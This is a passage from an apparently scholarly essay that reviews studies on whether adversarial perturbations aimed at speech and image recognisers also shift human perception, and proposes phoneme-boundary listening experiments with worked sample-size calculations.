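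The 70.6% may be somewhat high. When Lepori and Firestone repeated the task with extra reminders of the instructions, the 73 people who passed the checks were 63.8% accurate. The model above predicts a lower score for single clips even if people hear just as much in them. A listener who judges one clip at a time, and is equally willing to answer "speech" or "non-speech", is right with probability Φ(d′/2). Using the d′ from each of the two results for pairs, the model predicts 65% and 60% for single clips, and the actual figure was 62.2%.

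The phrase tasks tested whether people understood any of the words. For example, they heard "It is no use crying over spilled" and chose between "milk" and "medicine". Lepori and Firestone used the 20 phrases that people had most often identified correctly as speech, so these were probably easier than average.

In the first version, people could replay the clip after seeing the options. Seeing "milk" might have reminded them of the saying and helped them hear it in the noise. Lepori and Firestone therefore reran the task with the options hidden until the clip had finished. On trials where people played the clip only once, they chose the right word 69.8% of the time, so they had understood something before they saw the options. People chose when to replay a clip, though, and may have replayed the clearer ones less often.

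A listener can choose "milk" after hearing one telling word, such as "crying", but needs almost every word to solve a problem such as "six minus two". Someone who heard only "minus" could still do better than chance by choosing the smaller answer, because subtracting single digits gives small numbers more often than large ones. Lepori and Firestone checked the trials in which choosing the smaller answer for "minus" or the larger for "plus" would have been wrong, and people were right on 67.8% of them. Hearing one of the two numbers as well would not have helped on these trials, because both options would still have been possible.

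Lepori and Firestone conclude that people can understand most or all of a garbled command, but the average accuracy suggests that their listeners usually did not. A listener would reach that average, 64.6%, by solving 29% of the sums and guessing the rest. The listeners also knew that every message was a sum with two single-digit numbers, which left only 110 possibilities. A phone's owner who suspects an attack has a similar advantage, because phones respond to a limited range of commands.

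### How the options affect the answer

Forced choice can also exaggerate the agreement between people and machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that people can predict the labels machines give to misleading images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied between people and between images. It seemed to come partly from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and the answer options, agreement fell almost to chance.

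This objection partly applies to the phrase tasks, where the wrong option came from an unrelated phrase and a small clue could rule it out. It matters less for the sums, because both options were numbers. Still, a forced choice shows only that people heard enough to prefer one option to the other. A listener who chooses "peach" over "cabbage" may have heard a sound much closer to "beach".

Garbled commands also differ from the perturbed recordings in most attacks. Garbling removes cues that people need, so the tests measured how much of the message people could still recover. When people succeeded, they heard the same words that Sphinx recognized. A perturbed recording of "beach" keeps the cues to the original word, so a test must show whether the added sound also makes people hear a little of "peach". Researchers have studied this kind of effect in much more detail with images.

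### Images shown for a fraction of a second

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), the image study that Markert cites, tested whether perturbations made to fool neural networks also affect people. The images came in three groups: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The researchers perturbed each image so that networks would label it as the other class in its group.

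They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because that makes it more likely to fool a network the attacker has never used. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they also blurred the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. People could see these changes but would generally still recognise the original object if given unlimited time.

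Thirty-eight people each saw an image for 63 or 71 ms, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 ms each, then pressed a button for one of the two categories. With so little time, they made mistakes even on unaltered images. A small effect of the perturbation could therefore change some of their answers.

As a control for the general loss of image quality, Elsayed and colleagues also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. This kept its strength and texture but broke its alignment with the picture. The original perturbations fooled two networks held out for testing 57% to 89% of the time, and the upside-down ones fooled them at most 1.5% of the time.

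People were also less accurate with the original perturbations than with the upside-down ones. Most people were tested on more than one group of images, which gave 91 sets of results. Elsayed and colleagues report that accuracy was lower with the original perturbation in 61 of these. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

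The upside-down control is imperfect because the original perturbation might hide an important detail, such as the edge of a cat's ear, that the upside-down version leaves visible. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, acknowledge this. When people had unlimited time for the cat and dog task, they misclassified 13.5% of the images with the original perturbation and 8.9% of the controls, so hidden details may account for some of the effect.

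Another part of the 2018 experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards "dog" or "cat", and made people choose between those two answers. Since the picture contained neither animal, the perturbation couldn't hide evidence for either one. Poor image quality would make people guess, but it wouldn't make them favour the answer the attacker wanted. In all three groups, people chose that answer significantly more than half the time. The preference was clear only when they answered quickly.

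### Choosing between two nearly identical images

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much fainter perturbations, which changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. They showed people two versions of the same image side by side, with no time limit and no patterns afterwards, and asked which looked more like a particular object, such as a cat (the example in the table). Each experiment had nearly 400 participants.

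| Original image | The two versions | Question | Share choosing as the networks predicted, above 50% (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | One more cat-like to the networks, one less | Which is more cat-like? | 3–5 points |
| Another object | One perturbed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5–7 points |
| Another object | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or truck-like) | 5–7 points |

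When both versions show a cat, people may prefer the sharper one. The mirrored control matches the strength and texture of the perturbation, but one version can still look more distorted. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the networks' choice did look more distorted, though a further test showed that people did not base their choices on distortion.

The experiment with two targets is the most convincing, because people gave different answers about the same pair of images depending on the question. Someone who always chose the clearer image, or always the more distorted one, would choose the same image for "cat" and for "truck". The question is odd because neither image looks like a cat or a truck. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

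The effect was small. With changes of at most 2 levels, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time in the experiment with two targets, while a network not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. People would average 52% if they noticed a relevant difference on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest. An experimenter needs about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference this small, and Vadillo and Santana had only 36 for their loud recordings.

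People made relatively few mistakes when naming the object in a single perturbed image, even with changes of 16 levels. The perturbation left the label unchanged but still influenced people slightly in the direction of the attack. A test that only had people name the object would have missed this influence. The influence doesn't show that the images were ambiguous to people, who could still easily tell what the object was.

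### Perturbations that change what people see

How much a perturbation affects people depends on the network used to make it. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring areas, with self-attention networks, which can compare distant parts of it directly. When people chose between perturbations from the two, they more often picked those from self-attention networks as looking like the target. This may be because those perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

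How the network that generates the perturbations was trained matters even more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from ordinary networks with those from networks trained to resist small perturbations. They showed people each image for 200 ms and had them choose from nine animal categories. Perturbations from the ordinary network barely affected people's choices. At the largest strength in the main tests, perturbations from a resistant network made people choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

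Gaziv and colleagues also blended each image with a real picture of the target animal. At the same overall strength as the perturbations, blending had almost no effect, so people were not just responding to the amount of change. On the usual scale for these networks, the strongest perturbations changed a typical pixel value by about 20 of 255 levels, more than the maximum of 16 in the side-by-side experiments. Most people no longer saw the original animal, so these perturbations did not preserve the label.

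This result supports the prediction from the earlier speech calculation that fooling a more robust recogniser should require more of a real phonetic change. But robust training may not make a network categorise inputs as people do, as the title of a more recent paper suggests, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). Even in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, it typically took a perturbation about twice as strong to cause as many errors in people as in a similarly trained network.

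### Images at a network's decision boundary

The hypothesis of shared ambiguity predicts that people will disagree about inputs for which a machine scores two answers almost equally. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested this with handwritten digits. They used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image in small steps. At each step, they adjusted the image so that a second network, which recognises digits, would come closer to assigning equal probability to two answers, such as "3" and "7". They also made images that one digit-recognising network classified with high confidence as "3" and another as "7".

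After excluding people who did badly on check questions, Wei and colleagues had 116,715 answers from 246 people for 19,943 images. On average, people mainly chose one or both of the intended digits for around 80% of the images. They counted an image as a success if at least 80% of answers were one of the two digits and each digit got at least 10%.

These criteria are generous, because each image got only about six answers. If five people answer "3" and one answers "7", the image counts as a success even though people largely agree on it, so one wrong key press can make a clear digit look ambiguous. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used far fewer people but gave each person who judged its duck–rabbit pictures 300 trials, to measure individual biases.

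Success depended heavily on the pair of digits. More than 35% of the images for 1 and 7, and for 4 and 9, met the criteria, compared with less than 3% for 7 and 8. People and networks may share a boundary mainly where the two categories look alike. If the same is true of speech, people and networks should find the same recordings ambiguous more often between "beach" and "peach" than between "yes" and "no".

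At first, a network's uncertainty was a poor guide to how much people would disagree. For one network, the correlation was only 0.08. This may be partly because Wei and colleagues deliberately included images that a network was confident about. After they retrained the network on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. So a network can learn which images divide people, but this one had not learned it from ordinary training on digits.

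Wei and colleagues also found that boundary images made without the diffusion model were often unrecognisable, and that people's answers to them were close to random. The diffusion model kept the images looking like digits, and the researchers filtered out many that people would probably not accept as digits. The experiment therefore shows that some images on a network's boundary are ambiguous to people, but not that typical ones are. An attacker who makes the smallest change that moves a clear image to the boundary will probably reach a quite different part of it.

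*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the method to facial expressions, and people disagreed to some extent about most of the images. It is hard to tell how much of their disagreement arose because the images were on the network's boundary, since people may also disagree about expressions in ordinary photographs.

### From images to sounds

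The brief display in the 2018 experiment has no direct equivalent in hearing, because a spoken word takes time. The first 63 ms of "beach" would contain little of the vowel. The display was short so that people would make mistakes on unaltered images. To get similar mistakes on unaltered audio, an experiment could use sounds near the phoneme boundary. It could also add background noise, as Varnet and colleagues did, but the noise could also cover the perturbation.

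An audio test should not copy the patterns shown after each image either, which were meant to interrupt the brain's processing of the image. A burst of noise right after a consonant would cover the start of the vowel, which helps listeners identify the consonant. The later image studies found effects without such patterns, so the patterns don't seem necessary.

Two versions of a sound are also harder to compare than two versions of an image. A person can look back and forth between two images, but has to hear two recordings one after the other. As in the ABX test, the demand on memory could hide a small shift within a category.

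The experiment with two targets would work well with speech. An experimenter could perturb one copy of "beach" towards "peach" and another towards "teach", then ask on some trials which copy sounds more like "peach" and on others which sounds more like "teach". A listener who just chose the copy with less hiss would choose the same one for both questions.

The size of the effect is much harder to carry over from images to audio. A change of 2 levels out of 255 is 42 dB below the full range of pixel values, and a change of 16 levels is 24 dB below. The usual −32 dB limit for audio perturbations falls between these, but that is weak evidence that the perturbations are equally noticeable, because the visibility of a fixed pixel change varies across an image and the audibility of a steady hiss varies across a recording. The phonemes in "beach" and "peach" are also much more alike than a cat and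 a truck, so even a faint perturbation might affect a larger share of answers than the 2 percentage points found with images.

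## Testing adversarial audio at the listener's phoneme boundary

No published experiment appears to have added adversarial perturbations to the steps of a phoneme continuum and asked people what they heard. The closest studies changed speech in other ways. Chandra and colleagues slowed words down to find ones that lie near listeners' boundaries. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, used the McGurk effect, in which video of a speaker's lips changes what the viewer hears. They estimated that a significant fraction of ordinary words and sentences are susceptible to it.

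In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted white noise until a word-recognising network responded to it, at a chosen stage of processing, almost exactly as it did to a clip of real speech. The network then gave both sounds the same label. People who had to pick the word from 793 options did much worse with sounds matched at the late stages. A network can therefore respond to a sound as if it were clear speech when people can't recognise it. But these sounds began as noise, so we can infer little from the result about a recording of "beach" that moves slightly towards "peach".

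Two proposed experiments could test that directly. The numbers are worked examples for a listener whose boundary is at 25 ms and whose identification function has a slope of 0.3 per ms.

### Different sounds with the same score

The tie experiment compares two sounds for which a recogniser gives "beach" and "peach" equal probabilities. The experimenter makes a VOT continuum between the words and finds the step that the recogniser scores as a tie, as Tuttösí and colleagues did for vowels with Whisper. The experimenter then takes the clear "beach" from the start of the continuum and computes the smallest perturbation that brings the recogniser to a tie.

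Listeners hear both sounds many times in mixed order and choose between the two words. If the ambiguity is shared, their answers should be split for both sounds. If the effect is machine-specific, their answers should be split for the continuum sound, but they should hear the perturbed one as "beach".

Saving the audio rounds every sample to a whole number, which may break a tie between the recogniser's scores. The experimenter should therefore run the recogniser again on the exact files that people will hear.

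The recogniser's boundary may also differ from the listener's. If the recogniser's is at 28 ms, the listener will answer "peach" to the continuum sound 71% of the time, and shared ambiguity predicts the same rate for the perturbed sound. The experiment still works because it compares the listener's answers to the two sounds with each other, not with 50%.

The effect could also be partly shared. Suppose the recogniser's boundary is at 25 ms, like the listener's, and the experimenter perturbs every step of the continuum until the recogniser scores it as a tie. Suppose also that each perturbation moves the sound a fraction f of the way to the boundary as the listener hears it. A step with a VOT of v then sounds like one with a VOT of v + f(25 − v), and the share of "peach" answers is

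P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3(1 − f)(v − 25)))

This is the ordinary identification function with its slope multiplied by 1 − f.

| VOT before the perturbation (ms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Peach" answers if f = 0 (machine-specific) | 0.1% | 1.1% | 18.2% | 81.8% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| "Peach" answers if f = 0.5 | 2.3% | 9.5% | 32.1% | 67.9% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| "Peach" answers if f = 1 (fully shared) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

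The recogniser scores all six sounds the same. If an experimenter perturbed only the clear "beach" at 0 ms, a perturbation that covered half the distance to the listener's boundary would produce only 2.3% "peach" answers, which the experimenter might dismiss as slips. The steps at 20 and 30 ms would show the effect much more clearly. Noise can also flatten the function, so the experiment needs the same steps with matched noise for comparison.

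Listeners can't be wrong about a sound on the phoneme boundary, so the experimenter has to compare how often they give each answer instead of counting errors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* defines a mistake as a label that differs from the one people gave the original image, but notes that an image's true class is hard to define if the image doesn't show a real object. A syllable that a computer has edited to be halfway between /b/ and /p/ has no true class either.

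The choice of recogniser could determine the result. Gaziv and colleagues found that image perturbations affect people far more when they come from a network trained to resist perturbations. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) report related evidence for hearing in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*. They synthesised sounds for which an ordinary network and a resistant one predicted different brain responses, then played them to people in a brain scanner. The resistant network's predictions were substantially better in every part of the auditory cortex they tested, a difference that had not shown up with natural sounds.

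The experimenter should therefore test both ordinary and robust recognisers, perhaps including the more robust Wav2Vec2 that Mousavi and colleagues trained. If the robust recogniser's perturbations affected listeners and the ordinary one's didn't, the experimenter would know that the method could detect an effect. If neither did, it would be harder to tell whether the perturbations affected only machines or the experiment was too insensitive to detect their effect on listeners.

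### Perturbing sounds at the listener's own boundary

The boundary experiment tests whether a perturbation changes a listener's identification function. Each listener first labels an unaltered continuum to locate their own boundary. They then label five steps, one at the boundary and the others 5 and 10 ms on either side of it. Each step comes in four versions: unaltered, with the perturbation, with the perturbation reversed in time, and with matched noise. Twenty trials of each version at each step would make 400 trials, or about 20 minutes at three seconds per trial.

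The perturbation should be one that an attacker might use, computed to make a recogniser transcribe a clear "beach" as "peach". The 27 dB signal-to-noise ratio in *TransferBreaker* is a realistic level. The steps of an edited continuum can share the same vowel and final consonant, so the experimenter can add the same perturbation to all of them. Because the perturbation was computed for a clear "b", it may work less well on other steps, so the experimenter should check that it raises the recogniser's score for "peach" at each one.

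Reversing the perturbation keeps its level and overall spectrum but breaks its alignment with the speech. *Can you hear me now?* used reversed commands for a similar purpose, and the image researchers flipped their perturbations. Reversal is a good control if the perturbation is about equally loud throughout, as in *TransferBreaker*, where its energy varies between frames by only about 5% of the average. But a perturbation that stays below the masking threshold is loud under the vowel and quiet in the pauses, so reversing it could put a burst of noise where the /b/ should be.

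Matched noise avoids that problem if the experimenter gives it the same spectrum and level as the perturbation in each short stretch of the recording. Matching the energy alone is not enough. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared its perturbations with random noise of the same energy. The random noise scored worse on computed measures of sound quality, probably because the researchers had kept their perturbations out of the highest and lowest frequencies. If they had used that noise as the control in a listening test, the perturbation might have seemed harmless only because the noise was unusually harsh.

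Bidelman, Bush and Boudreaux (2020), in *Effects of Noise on the Behavioral and Neural Categorization of Speech*, had people classify vowels on a continuum from /u/ to /a/, both in quiet and in noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 0 and −5 dB. Matched noise at a ratio of 27 dB would be far fainter and may have no measurable effect.

The experimenter also has to intermix trials of the four versions, so that any adjustment listeners make to the speaker affects all four alike. *Using Rational Models to Interpret the Results of Experiments on Accent Adaptation* describes how unusually distributed sounds can change both the position and the steepness of listeners' identification functions, and a speaker whose every /b/ is nearly a /p/ produces such an unusual distribution. Adding some clear examples of both words should make the adjustment smaller.

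### How many answers the experiment needs

Suppose the perturbation has the same effect on the listener as an extra 2 ms of VOT. It would raise the share of "peach" answers from 0.25% to 0.45% at a VOT of 5 ms, and from 50% to 64.6% at 25 ms.

*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives a general formula for the number of observations needed to detect a difference between two averages. For two shares, p₁ and p₂, it becomes

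n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent answers in each condition. The 1.960 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A slightly different version of the formula in *Statistical primer* gives almost the same results.

| VOT (ms) | "Peach" answers without the perturbation | "Peach" answers with it | Answers needed per condition | Answers needed if 2% of presses are random |
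|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.45% | 13,300 | 53,000 |
| 15 | 4.7% | 8.3% | 750 | 870 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 28.9% | 245 | 260 |
| 25 | 50% | 64.6% | 177 | 185 |

Testing a clear word requires about 75 times as many answers as testing a word on the boundary. The difference between the conditions is about 72 times smaller for a clear word, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. People's answers to clear words also vary less, which partly offsets the increase. By comparison, Vadillo and Santana's listening test produced 106 answers to perturbed commands.

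The last column accounts for listeners who occasionally press the wrong button. If a listener presses at random on 2% of trials, half of those presses will be "peach", which adds about one percentage point to both conditions. This addition hardly matters at the boundary, but for a clear word the accidental answers greatly outnumber those the experimenter is looking for. Gaziv and colleagues corrected each participant's results for such slips.

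The table also shows that the experimenter doesn't have to find the boundary exactly. A 5 ms error raises the number of answers from 177 to 245, but a 10 ms error raises it to 750. Individual boundaries can differ by much more than 10 ms, so each one is worth measuring.

Smaller shifts take many more answers to detect. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample. Detecting a 1 ms shift at the boundary would take about 700 answers per condition. The earlier calculation for a perturbation 40 dB below the speech predicted a shift of only 0.1 ms, which would take about 70,000.

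A second target would make the experiment more efficient. If the experimenter perturbs one copy of the boundary sound towards "peach" and another towards "beach", and each perturbation has the same effect as a 2 ms shift, listeners will answer "peach" 64.6% of the time for the first copy and 35.4% for the second. Detecting that difference takes only about 42 answers per condition. Any general effect of noise should also largely cancel out, because both copies are noisy.

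These calculations assume independent answers, but 177 answers from one person would show only that this person's boundary had moved. *Power contours* (2019) maps the combinations of participants and trials that give an experiment the same statistical power. Extra trials make each person's result more precise but don't reduce the real differences between people.

Suppose the average shift is 2 ms, but it varies between listeners with a standard deviation of 2 ms, or about 15 percentage points at the boundary. If m is the number of answers per person in each condition, the number of listeners needed is

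N = 7.85 × (0.15² + 0.479/m) / 0.146²

In the formula, 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, 0.479 is the randomness of single answers, and 0.146 is the average effect. The experiment needs 18 listeners with 20 answers per condition, 11 with 100, and at least nine however many answers each listener gives. The normal approximation slightly underestimates the number needed for such small groups, so the experimenter should add about two people. Differences between listeners' boundaries don't increase these numbers, because every listener hears every version.

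The experiment needs several speakers and several pairs of words, because the recordings are a sample too. An attacker computes each perturbation for a particular recording, and one perturbation might happen to put energy at a critical moment. A result from a single recording of "beach" would apply only to that recording, however many people heard it.

### What each result would mean

The boundary experiment could have four main results. The table shows three of them, using 0.2 as an example of a flatter slope. In the fourth, the perturbation and matched noise both produce the result in the second row.

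| VOT (ms) | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.7% | 18.2% | 50% | 81.8% | 95.3% |
| Shift of 2 ms towards "peach" | 8.3% | 28.9% | 64.6% | 89.1% | 97.3% |
| Flatter slope | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

At 20 ms, the shift and the flatter slope look almost the same. They differ at the steps above the boundary, where the shift increases "peach" answers and the flatter slope reduces them. An experiment that used only the step at 25 ms would miss the flatter slope.

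Finding no shift in the phoneme boundary would be stronger evidence that a perturbation preserves the words than a test with clear speech could provide. It would not show that people can't detect the perturbation. The experimenter should also report how large a shift is consistent with the data. With 177 answers per condition, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points, or about 1.4 ms, either way. This would rule out a large phonetic effect, but not a shift of 1 ms.

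If the perturbation moved listeners towards "peach", the recogniser's error, and neither control did, people and the machine would share part of the effect. Listeners' answers would also distinguish the perturbed version from the original, which would disprove the claim that people can't detect the perturbation in these sounds.

An ABX test could easily miss such a shift. If listeners compared only the labels, the formula for predicting discrimination from identification gives 51% correct answers for shares of 50% and 64.6%. Distinguishing that from guessing would take about 17,000 trials. Listeners who heard finer detail would do better, but a score near 50% in a small test is weak evidence that the consonant hasn't changed.

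The perturbation could shift answers at the boundary and weaken the evidence for a clear word such as "beach" without making people mishear it. In the logistic function, an extra 2 ms of VOT multiplies the odds of a "peach" answer by about 1.8, whatever the starting VOT. At the boundary, even odds become 1.8 to 1, which changes many answers. At 5 ms, odds of about 1 to 400 become about 1 to 220, and the listener still hears "beach" more than 99% of the time.

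The effect on clear words might be smaller still. A perturbation might alter a weak cue that people use only near the boundary, as native English speakers did with the timing of a sentence. The experimenter could check this by having listeners rate clear sounds on a scale from "beach" to "peach".

If matched noise shifted the boundary as much as the adversarial perturbation did, the result would support a machine-specific effect, because noise in general would explain the shift. This might happen because a hiss after the release resembles the puff of air in a /p/. But the result would undermine the claim that nobody can hear the perturbation, and it would mean that words near the boundary are less secure. Failing to find a significant difference wouldn't be enough to establish that the shifts are equal. The confidence interval for the difference would also have to be narrow.

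**A flatter slope** would mean that the perturbation makes both words less distinct without favouring the attacker's choice. That would undermine the claim that nobody can detect the perturbation and weaken the claim that it preserves the words. With a slope of 0.2, listeners would hear "peach" in 4.7% of trials at 10 ms, compared with 1.1% before. They would also make more mistakes with "peach" itself. If matched noise flattened the slope equally, the cause would probably be ordinary masking.

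Labels alone can't show whether listeners' perception had become more gradient or less consistent, but rating scales like those of Kim and colleagues can.

### Rare sounds and unexpected words

Someone might object that speakers seldom produce a sound halfway between /b/ and /p/. Suppose that one /b/ in a hundred falls within 5 ms of the listener's boundary. A shift of 2 ms would change the listener's answer for about an eighth of these, or one /b/ in 800. A perturbation that causes a shift of this size would hardly change how often people mishear ordinary speech.

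The boundary experiment instead tests whether the perturbation affects the phonetic evidence at all, and a small effect is easiest to measure at the boundary. Its results should also be somewhat relevant to natural speech. Hitchcock and Koenig had adults label /b/, /d/, /p/ and /t/ in recordings of two-year-olds, and found boundaries comparable to those for adult speech. Chandra and colleagues estimated that more than 2% of common words have a version near some unexpected boundary, which suggests that unclear words aren't extremely rare, though their clips were synthetic and slow.

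In a forced choice between "beach" and "peach", a listener who heard "teach" or "each" would still have to pick one of the two. If the perturbation made some sounds resemble "teach", listeners' guesses could make the slope look flatter. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the forced choice in their first image experiment could hide a third category in the same way.

People's mishearings are hard to anticipate. When Chandra and colleagues slowed "third" to 0.75 times its normal speed, 29% of people typed "food" or "foot", which few experimenters would have offered as options. Letting people type their answers on some trials would reveal such mishearings. A longer list of options would also help, such as the ten digits Wei and colleagues offered.

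The experimenter could also play two versions of a sound and ask which is more like "peach". This question makes sense even if neither version sounds much like "peach", so it works for clear words too. A listener who hears VOT with a random error of about 6 ms would choose the version with the extra 2 ms about 59% of the time, a preference that takes roughly 225 trials to detect. People may do worse because they have to remember both versions.

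### Perturbations of whole sentences

The tie experiment tests one consonant, so it suits only attacks that replace a word with a similar one. Many attacks replace an entire sentence, and Dar and colleagues associate attacks on phrases with changes to vowels as well as consonants. When "good morning" becomes "delete all data", it isn't clear which phoneme should compete with the /g/ of "good".

To adapt the boundary experiment, the experimenter could replace the /g/ in the recording with steps of a continuum from "good" to "could", then add the perturbation for "delete all data". The listener would label the first word, ideally in a sentence where both words make sense. Since the attack doesn't aim at "could", the experimenter should look for a boundary shift in either direction. Editing the consonant might stop the attack from working, so the experimenter would also have to check how the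 recogniser transcribes the edited recording.

A full test would repeat this for several consonants and vowels, each with its own boundary. Small effects could add up slowly over a sentence. If a sentence had ten consonants as clear as the /b/ at 5 ms, and the perturbation had the effect of a 2 ms shift on each, it would add about two percentage points to the chance that a listener mishears at least one. Hearing the whole of "delete all data" would require many large changes at once, and a shift in one consonant would not be evidence that a listener could hear the full phrase.

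### Plausible audio

Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that adversarial audio only has to be plausible, so attackers may not need imperceptible perturbations. They call a recording imperceptible if people can't distinguish it from the original under a variety of listening conditions, and plausible if people trained to recognise abnormal recordings think it could have come from a natural source, such as a noisy phone line. Every imperceptible recording is plausible, but a recording with an obvious hiss can be plausible too.

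Travers and colleagues argue, partly on practical grounds, that an attacker doesn't need to make a recording indistinguishable from the original, because someone checking it usually doesn't have the original to compare it with. They also consider imperceptibility impossible to verify, because a proper test would have to cover differences in training, hearing, equipment, volume and background noise. Plausibility is easier to test because it depends on a particular use.

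The test used attacks on systems that identify speakers by voice. Online participants first heard six examples with the correct ratings, then rated 30 recordings as normal, abnormal or unsure. The analysis included 119 people.

| Recording | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Randomly selected, unaltered | 30% |
| Noisy, unaltered | 46% |
| A command hidden in a song | 94% |
| An added tone | 94% |

A song is obviously suspicious when a customer is supposed to be speaking. But people rated one clearly audible perturbation as normal five percentage points more often than they did the noisy unaltered recordings. All the attacks at that strength still seemed abnormal more often than the randomly selected speech, so whether they seem plausible depends on how bad a normal recording can sound.

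Newer work often aims for something close to plausibility. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* resynthesises the speech, and the recogniser still had a word error rate of 78% when smartphones recorded the audio from a loudspeaker. To show that the audio stays close to the original, the paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between the spectrograms of one example. Such a measure could easily miss a changed consonant, because the 25 ms difference between a /b/ and a /p/ is only 2.5% of a one-second clip.

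Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate whether the speaker's voice had stayed the same. One of the rival attacks in their study scored 3.32 for content but 1.66 for voice. A recording like that might seem plausible to a stranger but suspicious to anyone who knows the speaker.

An audible hiss or a small shift in a phoneme boundary won't necessarily expose an attack that only needs to sound plausible. The boundary experiment also has some of the weaknesses that Travers and colleagues describe, since a listener with poor headphones might miss a perturbation that others would hear. Comparing each listener's answers across test conditions reduces the effect of differences in equipment, but the results would still apply only to similar listening conditions.

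However, testing whether audio sounds plausible can't replace testing which words listeners hear. If an attack resynthesised "beach" as a natural-sounding "peach", listeners would notice nothing abnormal, and "peach" would be the correct transcription.
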